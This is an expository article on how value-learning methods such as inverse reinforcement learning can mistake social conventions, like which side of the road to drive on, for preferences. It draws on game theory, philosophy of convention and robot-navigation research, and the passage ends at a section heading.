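# Mistaking conventions for preferences when inferring values from social behavior

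## What conventions, norms and preferences are

Nearly everyone drives on the right in the United States and on the left in England. Drivers keep to the side that others use in order to avoid collisions, and either side would work as long as everyone chose the same one. A convention is a pattern of behavior that people follow because others do, when a different pattern would have worked about as well. Much of greeting, etiquette, money and technical standards is conventional in this sense. This matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers want machines to learn what people value by observing what they do. A machine that observed only traffic could easily conclude, wrongly, that Americans prefer the right side of the road.

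### Coordination games and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the drivers' situation as two drivers approaching each other, each able to keep left or keep right. In *Convention for One* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses the simplest payoffs that capture the problem, giving each driver 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not.

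| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. This is a coordination game, meaning that each person does best by fitting their action to the other's, and there is more than one way to do so. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pattern of behavior in which no one can gain by changing only their own action. Suppose both drivers keep right. If A alone moves to the left, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the same is true for B, so "both right" is an equilibrium. "Both left" is an equilibrium for the same reason. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, since either driver could go from 0 to 1 by switching. The payoffs are the same whether both drivers keep left or both keep right.

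Most real conventions suit some people better than others. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, describes two people who want to spend time together, but one prefers golf and the other prefers opera. Each gets 2 from doing their own favorite activity together, 1 from doing the other's favorite together, and 0 from going alone. Once the pair has settled on golf, the opera lover goes to golf every time, because going to the opera alone would reduce her payoff from 1 to 0. Someone who saw only the outings would wrongly infer that she prefers golf.

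People also solve many coordination problems without any convention. Pedestrians in a busy market avoid one another without a rule about who passes where. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, studied why some activities acquire conventions and others do not. They recruited 568 people online and paired them in a game with two targets, one worth one cent and the other worth either two or four cents. If both players reached for the same target, neither got paid. Pairs who could change course mid-round settled into more stable patterns from round to round when the gap between the prizes was larger. The effect disappeared when players had to commit in advance, and the stakes were pennies, so the evidence is limited. Still, it suggests that very regular behavior can be a sign of how much people lose by failing to coordinate, rather than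 how much they like what they do.

### Lewis's definition

Most philosophers who write about convention start from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), if only to disagree with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his analysis, a regularity in the way a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone follows the regularity.
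2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way. On the road, all of them put any match above any mismatch.
4. Each person wants everyone to follow the regularity, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the existing one, that each person would want everyone to follow on the same proviso.

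Lewis adds that these facts must be common knowledge in the population, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. His final version replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", which allows for exceptions such as the occasional driver on the wrong side of the road.

The fourth condition requires more than equilibrium. Drivers under a keep-right convention do best by keeping right themselves, and they also want other drivers to keep right. Most importantly, people who follow a convention do have a preference, but it is conditional on what others do. On any ordinary day, an American driver prefers the right strongly enough to panic if she finds herself on the left. If others kept left, she would want the left just as strongly, and Swedish drivers did change sides together in 1967. An observer who concludes that the American driver prefers the right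 is therefore correct, and makes the error at issue only by treating her conditional preference as unconditional.

Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of this analysis. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. He holds that their language is still conventional, and that the arbitrariness lies in their situation rather than in what they think about it. If he is right, and the case seems persuasive, people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists, and an observer who asked them whether one exists would get the wrong answer. Other philosophers hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees.

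Margaret Gilbert also objects that a social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention. Gilbert concludes that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. One could instead keep Lewis's general picture and call sending thank-you notes a social norm rather than a convention.

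### Tastes and social norms

Drawing that line requires a more careful definition of preference, which Bicchieri gives in *Diagnosing Norms*, a later chapter from her book *Norms in the Wild*. In her usage, people prefer something if they are disposed to choose it, all things considered, even if they don't like it better. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it will choose vanilla, and so prefers vanilla. A preference is unconditional if the person would make the same choice whatever others did or thought, and socially conditional if the choice depends on what others do or expect.

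An unconditional preference for an action is a taste, and many people can happen to share one. When it rains, most people in a street put up umbrellas. Each of them knows that the others do it too, but that is not why anyone does it. Bicchieri calls a pattern like this, which arises from many people separately meeting the same need, a custom. She recalls computer students at Carnegie Mellon University who went through the winter snow in T-shirts and flip-flops, and whose example did not persuade anyone else to leave a coat at home.

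Conditional preferences depend on expectations. Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A convention needs only empirical expectations. For example, a visitor to England who expects the traffic to keep left will keep left, regardless of what anyone thinks visitors ought to do. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that most people who matter to them follow it and that most of those people think it ought to be followed.

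Sanctions usually back up the second belief. A sanction is any cost that others impose for a breach, from a frown to exclusion from the group. Conventions don't need sanctions because breaking one already hurts the person who breaks it. But a person can gain by breaking a norm of fairness or reciprocity, as when whoever cuts the cake takes the larger slice. *The Rules We Live By* describes the situations in which such norms arise as mixed-motive games, in which people can gain by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Some people conform even without the threat of sanctions, because they accept that others are entitled to expect it of them. Some norms are what researchers call silly rules, meaning enforced rules with no discernible direct effect on welfare.

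| Pattern | Each person follows it because | If others stopped | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | it suits them | they would carry on | umbrellas in the rain |
| Convention | others follow it | they would switch with the others | side of the road |
| Social norm | others follow it and think one ought to | many would be tempted to stop | waiting one's turn in a line |

The third column shows the practical difference, which an observer who sees only the practice in its normal state does not see. Bicchieri notes that a custom and a practice that rests on expectations may look identical from outside. To tell them apart, she suggests changing people's expectations in an experiment and seeing whether their behavior follows, or, less reliably, asking what they would do if most others acted differently.

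A practice can be far more common than support for it. Bicchieri reproduces UNICEF survey figures on female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49. In Burkina Faso in 2006, prevalence was 72.5 percent and support for the practice was 11.1 percent. In Sudan the figures were 89.3 and 23.7 percent, but in Chad they were close, at 44.9 and 49.4 percent. One explanation is that many women privately oppose the practice, believe they are alone in this, and go along with it because they fear their neighbors' judgment. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The surveys cannot confirm it, because interviewers asked women for their own views but not what they thought other women's views were. Prevalence among adults also reflects decisions families made years earlier, so some of the gap may come from opinions changing over time. Either way, anyone who inferred support from prevalence in Burkina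 Faso would have greatly overestimated it.

### Greetings, table manners and trading signals

Actual practices move between these categories. Groups may shake hands, bow or kiss on the cheek, and O'Connor treats greeting as a classic convention because any of these works once a group has settled on it. But pointedly failing to greet an acquaintance gives offense. Greeting people at all has therefore become a norm, at least where omitting it signals contempt, even though the form of the greeting is conventional.

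Etiquette has often developed in the same way. Bicchieri draws on the sociologist Norbert Elias's history of table manners. Thirteenth-century writers excused a peasant who slurped from his spoon or put a gnawed bone back in the common dish, but a nobleman who did so met with contempt, because courtly manners marked his class. Today most people wouldn't blow their nose in a tablecloth even when alone. Because the rule no longer depends on an audience, it is hard to say whether they are following a norm or have acquired a taste.

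Technical standards tend to stay closer to the pure case. Traders on stock exchange floors have used finger signals to show how many shares they want to buy or sell. A trader who invents her own signals fails to make her trade, but she commits no offense. Bicchieri adds that a trader does not much mind if a few others ignore the code, provided the system survives. This attitude is weaker than the one Lewis's fourth condition requires. File formats work similarly. People save documents in a format their colleagues can open, and many have no opinion about its merits.

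Driving is a popular example of a convention, but a less pure one than the trading floor. A driver on the wrong side endangers other people, who blame him, and he is usually breaking the law. Lewis expected conventions to become norms in this way, because a person who breaks one acts against everyone's preferences, including his own. Gilbert replies that this shows only a tendency, and that rational people could in principle keep up a convention without ever reproaching anyone. For an observer, the tendency matters more than this possibility, because people will sanction departures from many practices that began as arbitrary solutions to a coordination problem.

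### Inferring values from behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to score well on a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent is supposed to want. Such functions are hard to write by hand. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh remarks that people who are asked what they want from a self-driving car answer "collision avoidance", yet a car that pursues safety above all else drives too slowly, brakes until its passengers feel sick, and stops in the street for a plastic bag. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behavior and infers the reward function that the behavior appears to serve. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its early mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL is attractive because people can often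 show what they cannot specify. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, extend this reasoning from driving to language models, where helpfulness is just as hard to put into a formula. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the idea part of a general program for safe AI, in which a machine should aim only to realize human values and should begin uncertain about what they are. In a conference talk, Russell (2017) said that human behavior is the best source of information about those values. The machine need not come to share the wants it infers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that learns from someone's mornings that she wants coffee. The robot should fetch the coffee, not want some itself. They also note that many different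 reward functions generally fit the same behavior, so an algorithm needs some further principle for choosing among them.

Researchers have already tried this kind of learning on etiquette. Quanta Magazine reports that in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, a two-armed robot watched a person lay a table with the fork to the left of the plate. At first the robot could not determine whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but after a few more demonstrations it could. More demonstrations of the same sort would not have shown whether the person likes forks on the left or is only following the custom, because the fork ends up in the same place either way.

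## How a learner can read a convention as a preference

A machine that infers values from traffic has the same problem as the robot that learned to lay a table. A short calculation shows how its inference can go wrong.

### Three drivers who behave alike

Imagine a town where a share p of drivers keep right. Each time a driver meets someone who keeps to the same side as she does, she gains b, the coordination benefit. Keeping right also gives her t, her taste for the right, whatever anyone else does, and t is negative if she dislikes the right. On average, keeping right is worth pb + t to her and keeping left is worth (1 − p)b. The difference is

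b(2p − 1) + t.

People do not always pick the better option, so models of choice usually allow for some noise. In a common model, the difference in value divided by the amount of noise equals the log-odds of keeping right, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of keeping right divided by the probability of keeping left. With the noise set at 1, the expression above is the driver's log-odds. (Setting it hides a further ambiguity, since doubling b, t and the noise together would leave her behavior unchanged.)

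Now suppose that 98 percent of the town keeps right, and that this driver also does so 98 percent of the time. Her log-odds are ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89, and 2p − 1 is 0.96. An observer can therefore work out that

0.96b + t = 3.89

but cannot work out b and t separately. Very different people satisfy the equation, among them the three in this table.

| Driver | b | t | Keeps right where 98% do | Where half do | Where 2% do |
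|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0 | 3.89 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Conformer | 4.05 | 0 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Reluctant driver | 6 | −1.87 | 98% | 13% | 0.05% |

The enthusiast strongly prefers the right and doesn't care what others do. The conformer has no preference for either side. The reluctant driver dislikes the right, but she dislikes mismatches more. In their home town, the three drivers' behavior is indistinguishable. In a town where only 2 percent keep right, 2p − 1 becomes −0.96, and their behavior differs. The enthusiast keeps right on 98 percent of trips, driving into oncoming traffic. The conformer switches to the left with the majority, and the reluctant driver keeps right about once in 2,000 trips.

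Real drivers stray far less often than 2 percent of the time, but a smaller figure would change only the numbers, not the conclusion. More data from the home town could not help the learner, but data from a left-driving town could, given some assumptions about what the two populations have in common.

The enthusiast is absurd, since nobody likes driving on the right enough to die for it. But a learner can't get this from the traffic data, so it has this knowledge only if somebody supplies it. Such knowledge is easier to supply for driving than for a practice such as sending thank-you notes, where an outsider could believe almost anything about people's motives.

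### Why a single-agent learner settles on a taste

IRL algorithms usually treat a reward function as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as speed, distance from the car ahead or position on the road. They search for weights that make the observed behavior likely. Single-agent IRL models only one person as an agent and treats everyone else as part of her surroundings, like the weather.

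If the features include the side of the road but nothing about what other people do, expect or punish, the model leaves out b. This has the same effect as setting b to 0, so the only taste that fits the data is 3.89. The algorithm therefore infers the enthusiast without comparing her with the conformer.

Putting b back into the model is not enough either, because p has the same value in every observation. Many algorithms choose among equally good fits by favoring small weights. One that penalized the squares of b and t equally would choose b = 1.94 and t = 2.02, which fits the home town as well as the other three pairs do. But these weights imply that the driver would keep right 54 percent of the time in the town where almost everyone keeps left, which none of the three drivers in the table would do. The near-even split between taste and coordination comes from the algorithm's preference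 for small weights, not from evidence about her.

Leaving out sanctions has a similar effect. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can buy the trinket or steal it, and it loses 100 if the shop catches it stealing. The paper uses the example to argue that a learner that watches a thief will learn to steal. The example can also be applied to a learner with no feature for the penalty. Buying is worth 30, and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so the agent pays if that chance is above 30 percent and steals if it is lower. The learner would conclude that the agent likes paying in a closely watched shop and likes stealing in a lax one, although the agent wants the same things in both.

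A learner can avoid mistaking the convention of driving on the right for a preference, because designers of driving rewards usually include collisions among the features. If the learner also knows that oncoming cars keep right, it can explain the driver's choice by her wish not to hit them, and a preference for the right adds little to the explanation. With an accurate model of English traffic, that learner will correctly predict that she keeps left in England.

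A learner that accounts for drivers' wish to avoid collisions can still mistake keeping right for a preference. Drivers also keep right on empty roads, out of habit or because a car may be coming around the bend or police may be nearby. If the learner finds no car for them to avoid, it may attribute this behavior to a preference for the right side. Most conventions also do not involve collisions. Someone who offers a hand where others bow suffers embarrassment, which is much harder to measure than a crash, so designers are more likely to leave it out of the learner's model.

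Recent work on self-driving cars shows both this failure and a way to avoid it, although it mostly concerns policies (rules for choosing actions) rather than inferred rewards. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and then ran it in a simulation of Boston. Imitation doesn't involve inferring a reward function, but the policy still behaved as if it preferred the left. In one scene, a car kept left and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four cars under the policy's control collided, and none reached its goal.

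Wang and colleagues then let copies of the policy practice with one another on a map of the new city. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road, with no term for which side of the road they drove on. After this practice, all four cars in the Boston scene kept right and reached their goals. For policies transferred from Boston to Singapore, the success rate rose from 42 percent to over 90 percent.

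The driving side cannot explain all of that improvement. Before the extra practice, 36 percent of the Singapore runs involved leaving the road and 20.5 percent ran out of time, while only 3.9 percent involved a collision. The two cities' roads and junctions also differ. The same problem affects a test in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026). A model trained only on data from Boston had a collision rate of 0.01 percent there, which rose to between 0.10 and 0.51 percent in three parts of Singapore.

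The cars also had help from maps that included the direction of traffic. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a simulator that stores each lane's direction of travel, and a reward that penalizes driving against it, whichever side of the road the lane is on. Policies trained only on American maps drove on the left in Singapore without further training. This design sensibly treats the side of the road as a fact about the place and not as something drivers want. But it works because somebody had already written the convention into the map, and nobody has drawn up a comparable map for greetings or table manners.

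### Three different errors

A learner that takes every right-keeping driver for an enthusiast may be making any of three mistakes, and they do different kinds of harm.

One mistake is to attribute a taste for driving on the right to a driver who is only conforming. The learner then correctly predicts what she will do at home but not what she would do elsewhere. An assistant that made this mistake might steer her toward holidays in countries where traffic keeps right, or count it as a loss to her if her own country switched sides. The harm is often small, because she doesn't object to the practice the assistant is trying to preserve.

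Missing a dislike is worse, since the learner gets the direction of the preference wrong. Suppose every driver in a town is reluctant to keep right, but they have all ended up doing so. Each gets about 4 from keeping right with the others (6 × 0.98 − 1.87) and would get about 6 if the whole town kept left, but nobody can gain by switching alone. A learner that read their behavior as a preference for keeping right would advise against a switch that would benefit everyone. Bicchieri's opera lover, who goes to golf every week for the company, is in the same position as long as the pair sticks with golf. Many of the women in Burkina Faso who lived with a practice that few of them supported may have been in that position too.

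The learner's remaining error is to treat each choice as separate evidence that drivers prefer the right. As the number of observed choices grows from 1,000 to a million, the standard error of its 3.89 estimate falls from about 0.23 to about 0.007, so it becomes extremely confident. But a town of conformers with b = 4.05 could have settled just as stably with 98 percent on the left, and which side it settled on depends on its history. If a coin toss had decided the side a century ago, observing a million drivers today would tell the learner how the coin landed but nothing about which side anyone prefers.

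A learner can make this mistake even when some people have a real preference. Suppose that the first few drivers in the town slightly preferred the right, and that later drivers simply followed them. The learner would be correct to infer a slight preference among the first drivers, but wrong to count the followers as further evidence of it. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, a learner that counted every driver this way would have inferred that millions of people preferred the left and, soon afterwards, that nearly the same people preferred the right.

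Correcting one of these errors may not correct the others. A learner could accurately model each driver's wish to match other people and still give a large country's convention more weight than a small country's when estimating what people in general like.

### Passing sides in robot rewards

Robots that move among pedestrians are a good place to check whether designers put conventions into reward functions. These robots often have to pass people in corridors, and which side to pass on is a convention, much like which side of the road to drive on.

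In 2016, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues taught a robotic wheelchair to move among people by fitting a model to pedestrians' paths (*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). One dataset came from four people who spent an hour walking between numbered spots in a room, reading newspaper articles there and getting in one another's way. Some of the model's features described how people walk, such as travel time, acceleration and distance from other people. Others described the choice between distinct routes, including the side on which people pass each other.

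Kretzschmar and colleagues measured the passing side by tracking how the line from one walker to the other rotates as they go by. It turns one way if they pass on the right and the other way if they pass on the left. The algorithm gave this rotation a weight in a cost function, and the probability of a route fell exponentially with its cost, much as in the choice model for the drivers above. The passing side therefore became part of something very close to a reward function, and they wrote that the model could learn "cultural preferences of passing on a specific side".

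Their model is not a clear case of single-agent error, though, because it covers the paths of everyone in an encounter jointly and assumes that they cooperate, so the robot expects the pedestrian to move to the matching side. But the weight cannot depend on local custom. In a building where people pass on the other side, the robot would expect them to step the wrong way until someone retrained it. This was a reasonable simplification for a robot meant to copy the pedestrians in one place.

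In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) set the reward by hand. They rewarded simulated agents for reaching the goal and penalized them for collisions and whenever another agent was in the wrong position for the local rule. They trained a left-handed and a right-handed version. The right-handed version, which taught agents to pass on the right, penalized an agent when an oncoming agent was ahead and to the right, for example. In tests with two agents, each version passed on its own side 98 percent of the time. For trials in a university building, they chose the right-handed version because people in North America keep right.

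The designers clearly knew they were dealing with a convention, and they did not infer anyone's values. Still, the reward they wrote has the form of a preference. It has no term for what the surrounding people do, so the robot is penalized for passing on the left even in a crowd where everyone else passes on the left. A second learner that recovered this reward perfectly from the robot's movements would find a real dislike of passing on the left, which the designers had included as a stand-in for the convention.

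In a third version, which had no penalty for either side, the agents still passed on the right in 90 percent of the two-agent tests. The reward had no side term, so the true value of t was 0. An observer who explained the agents' behavior by taste alone would have reported a taste of 2.2, the log-odds of 90 percent. The agents had apparently fallen into a habit that resolved head-on encounters. Chen and colleagues say that in an earlier version of the method, such habits depended largely on the network's starting values and on the random training cases. The third version's habit did not match any human custom, since the agents passed on the right and also tended to overtake on the right.

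Some robots were explicitly instructed to keep to one side before these systems were built. According to *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), a 2009 system included keeping to the right of a hallway as a constraint. The same paper reports that later, in 2018, Johnson and Kuipers designed an algorithm that let a robotic wheelchair learn the right-hand rule by observing pedestrians. *SRL-ORCA* (2023) penalizes an agent for overtaking another on the right, and *Look Further* (2026) describes a planner that places a higher cost on one side of each person so that the robot passes on the culturally normal side.

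Some newer systems keep the passing side separate from what the robot has learned. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes it a setting that an operator can choose when the robot goes into service, from −1 for passing on the left to +1 for passing on the right, with 0 for no preference. In simulated encounters, a measure of which side the robot took went from −0.705 at one end of the range to +0.763 at the other, and was close to zero at the neutral setting. The planner that generates the training examples still includes a penalty for the passing side, but the finished robot can switch sides without retraining. This avoids the mistake by giving the decision to a person. Schaible and colleagues leave to future work a robot that chooses its own settings from its surroundings.

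An experiment suggests that people care little about which side they pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 participants walk back and forth along a hallway while a robot came the other way. In 69 percent of encounters, the two passed on the conventional side. The two robot programs that signaled no side and left the choice to the human followed the convention most often, in 81 and 76 percent of encounters, but got the lowest ratings. Another program picked a side at random and signaled it early. It followed the convention only about half the time, yet the encounter was safely settled 1.22 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.28 and 0.08 seconds for the two programs that gave no signal.

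In the terms of the driving example, this looks like a large b and a small t: people cared more about knowing which way the robot was going than about which way it went, though the evidence is suggestive at best. Goyal and colleagues point out that participants may have disliked the silent programs because the robot seemed to block their path or come too close. The program with random sides also got worse ratings than two others that adapted to the person, perhaps because people like to be accommodated. A learner that looked only at the 69 percent would have missed all of this.

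### A wrong model of the person

Reading a convention as a taste is a special case of a wider problem in IRL. To infer what someone wants, an algorithm needs a model of how wants produce behavior, and if that model is wrong, the inferred wants may be wrong too. Researchers call such a model misspecified. In the driving example, a model without b is misspecified. Adding b alongside t brings the truth into the model but leaves a failure of identification, because one town's traffic is not enough to single out the truth from the other possibilities.

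Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three models of behavior that researchers use most. The first assumes that people always choose the best action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely, as in the calculation above. The third assumes that people act as randomly as they can while still doing as well as they do. Skalse and Abate argue that all three are too simple for human beings, and they work out mathematically how far a person can depart from each before the inferences fail. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

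These results do not specifically address conventions, and they prove that large errors can occur without establishing how often they do. But one result is directly relevant to traffic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wide class of behavioral models is not robust to mistakes about the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next situation after each action. In single-agent IRL, the transition function includes the other drivers' behavior. If the learner wrongly believes that oncoming cars will always swerve out of the way, driving on the left looks safe to it, and it could explain why nobody does so by inferring that people prefer the right. Including collisions among the features therefore helps only to the extent that the learner understands how other people drive.

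Arnold and colleagues have a more radical objection. A person waiting in a line may say that she wants a ticket, or that this is how lines work, and they argue that a system that only tracks preferences cannot explain the same behavior in such different ways. They want machines to represent norms explicitly. The objection seems right against a learner that models only the enthusiast's kind of motive, but it is weaker against IRL in general. A model that contained both b and p could at least represent a driver as keeping right because others do, and could predict what she would do if they stopped. To estimate b, though, the learner has to treat the other drivers as people with aims and expectations of their own, which multi-agent IRL attempts to do.

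## The view that modelling the whole game solves the problem

A driver who keeps right is responding to other drivers, who are also responding to her. Multi-agent IRL infers all their rewards together. On the most ambitious view of this method, a learner that models the interaction correctly needs no separate concept of a convention or norm, because a convention is an equilibrium of people's real payoffs, and those payoffs explain why people conform.

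This view has much in its favor. A reward function that can depend on other people's actions can include the coordination benefit b, so the taste t no longer has to account for everything the driver does. A learner that estimated both correctly could work out which side she would drive on in England and whether her town would be better off on the left. It also wouldn't treat each driver's choice as separate evidence of a preference for the right, because the equilibrium explains each choice by the choices of the others.

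The game can also include norms. A frown or a fine is an action that leaves the person who receives it worse off, so it can be modelled like any other action. The people who frown have payoffs of their own. On this view, people wait their turn in a line because none of them would gain by pushing in, given how the others would react. Adding a separate variable for the norm would count the same pressure twice.

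### How multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning works

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, start from what they call an inverse game, which is a game with the payoffs left out, together with a record of how its players behave. A typical method then goes through these steps:

1. The analyst lists the players, the actions open to each, and the way those actions change the situation.
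2. The learner estimates how often each player takes each action in each situation.
3. It proposes a reward function for every player, which may depend on everyone's actions.
4. For each player in turn, it holds the others' behavior fixed and calculates the most that she could gain by acting differently.
5. If nobody could gain, the observed behavior is an equilibrium under the proposed rewards, and the learner counts them as feasible.

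Many rewards pass this test. Suppose two drivers, A and B, always keep right. The fourth step requires only that A do at least as well on the right as on the left when B keeps right. It doesn't limit A's payoffs when B keeps left, because B never does. All three of these rewards for A are therefore feasible.

| A's reward | A right, B right | A left, B right | A right, B left | A left, B left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
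| Wants to match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Likes the right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) makes the same point with the stag hunt, a coordination game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares. A learner that sees both hunt stag could infer that each gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they choose differently, and −1 if both hunt hare. Under those rewards, each hunter does better by hunting stag whatever the other does, so the learner would have mistaken coordination for a preference for stag.

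The bottom row of the table fits any behavior. Researchers usually rule out such answers by restricting rewards to a family with a few adjustable numbers, as the driving model does with b and t, or by adding a principle for choosing among feasible rewards. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the whole set of feasible payoffs and leaves the choice for later. This seems more honest, since a learner that reported all three rows would not have mistaken anything for a preference.

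The set is hardest to estimate when people almost never take one of the actions, as is normal under an established convention. In an exact equilibrium, a player who sometimes takes each of two actions must find them equally good, or she would gain by dropping the worse one. If a driver never keeps left, the learner can infer only that left is no better for her than right, but if she deliberately keeps left even once in a million trips, it must infer that she is indifferent. Barbara and colleagues prove that because of this jump, no finite amount of data is enough in the worst case. The problem becomes solvable if the learner accepts approximate equilibria, but a stricter approximation requires more data.

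Models with noisy choice avoid the jump because they allow for an occasional trip on the wrong side, but they still can't separate taste from coordination. In the town where 98 percent keep right, a noisy equilibrium again requires only that 0.96b + t = 3.89, so the learner still needs a second equation to solve for b and t.

### Evidence from a second town

A town with the opposite convention can supply a second equation. If drivers with the same b and t keep right only 2 percent of the time there, then −0.96b + t = −3.89. Solving the two equations gives t = 0 and b = 4.05. The learner has correctly identified a population of conformers, using no concept of a convention beyond the equilibrium itself.

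The calculation assumes that payoffs are the same in both towns. Without that assumption, the behavior would fit equally well with people in one town loving the right and people in the other loving the left. Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right is better evidence than a comparison of two countries, because mostly the same people drove before and after it.

*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) works out how much variation of this kind a learner needs. It studies games that continue over time, such as airlines deciding each quarter whether to serve a route, and assumes that payoffs stay the same across environments. A payoff that is high when a rival is present and low when it is absent can look identical to one that never depends on the rival, as long as the two have the same average under the rival's usual behavior. To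 tell them apart, the learner has to see the rival behave differently; seeing the same rival behavior under conditions where actions have different effects on the future is not enough. In the paper's smallest example, which has two situations and two actions for each player, a learner that places no restrictions on payoffs needs to see at least three patterns of rival behavior. Two towns are enough for the driving model only because it has two unknowns and ignores the future.

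Even then, the environments may be too similar to be useful. If a rival enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three environments, the differences are enough to identify payoffs in principle but too small to estimate them well in practice. In the driving case, if the learner watches a conformer make 1,000 trips at home and 1,000 in a town where 97 percent keep right, the standard error of its estimate of b is about 16, so b could be almost anything. If only 2 percent keep right in the second town, the standard error is about 0.17. Getting the same precision from the similar town would take roughly 9,000 times as many trips.

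Liu and Lin find this weakness in real data. On 241 American routes where both American Airlines and Southwest appear, Southwest was active 95.4 percent of the time, so there are few observations of what American does when Southwest is absent. Of the payoff differences that depend on the rival and that the data can identify, the most favorable had an interval of uncertainty 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, compared with a range of 8.9 in observed behavior. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. Many conventions are more uniform than Southwest's schedule. Payoffs that depend on several people jointly are even harder to measure. For example, a guest might mind being underdressed only if both of the other guests have dressed up. When variation in others' behavior is ten times smaller, a payoff that depends on one other person takes about 100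 times as much data to measure, and one that depends jointly on two takes about 10,000 times as much.

### Separating altruism from tastes

A cook who passes ingredients to a colleague may like passing ingredients, or she may want the colleague to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to tell these motives apart. In their model, an agent's total reward is her own intrinsic reward plus her level of altruism times the average intrinsic reward of her companions. A level of 1 means she weighs their welfare as much as her own, 0 means she ignores it, and a negative level means she wants them to do badly.

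A learner that observes only one group can't determine the agents' intrinsic rewards, even if it already knows how altruistic everyone is. But Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that it can recover altruism exactly, and intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if it observes each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough. Within one group, a learner can overestimate a cook's altruism and still fit her behavior by adjusting its estimates of her tastes or her companions'. In another group, those same estimates give wrong predictions. As few as three groups can be enough, drawn from a pool with just one more agent than each group contains.

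They tested this in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. With a fixed amount of data, the error in the inferred intrinsic rewards was 0.016 when the data covered all three pairs and 0.225 when it all came from one pair, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. They then built artificial partners that used the inferred rewards to help a chef. The partner that had learned from all three pairs helped nearly as much as one that knew the true rewards. A partner built with an earlier method, which learned from a single pair, did not become more helpful as its altruism setting rose, and it sometimes made the chef worse off. An assistant that attributes to someone a preference she doesn't have could fail her in the same way.

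Using more groups did not always improve the estimates so much. In randomly generated three-player games, one of the new methods estimated altruism with an error of 0.059 from a single group and 0.040 from several. The method was less reliable with four players.

The main lesson, that changing someone's company can separate motives that look the same in one group, carries over to conventions only if the new company behaves differently. Moving Americans from one American town to another doesn't help, because drivers in both towns keep right. Another difficulty is that the model makes an agent's intrinsic reward depend only on the situation and her own action. In a single encounter between two drivers, A and B, A would then get the same intrinsic reward from keeping right whatever B did. Altruism could not explain her choice either, so the learner would have to infer a taste for keeping right.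 Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that the description of the situation can include the effects of joint actions. For example, a collision could be a situation that drivers dislike, but the analyst would still have to think of including less visible effects such as embarrassment.

### Rewards that are good enough for planning

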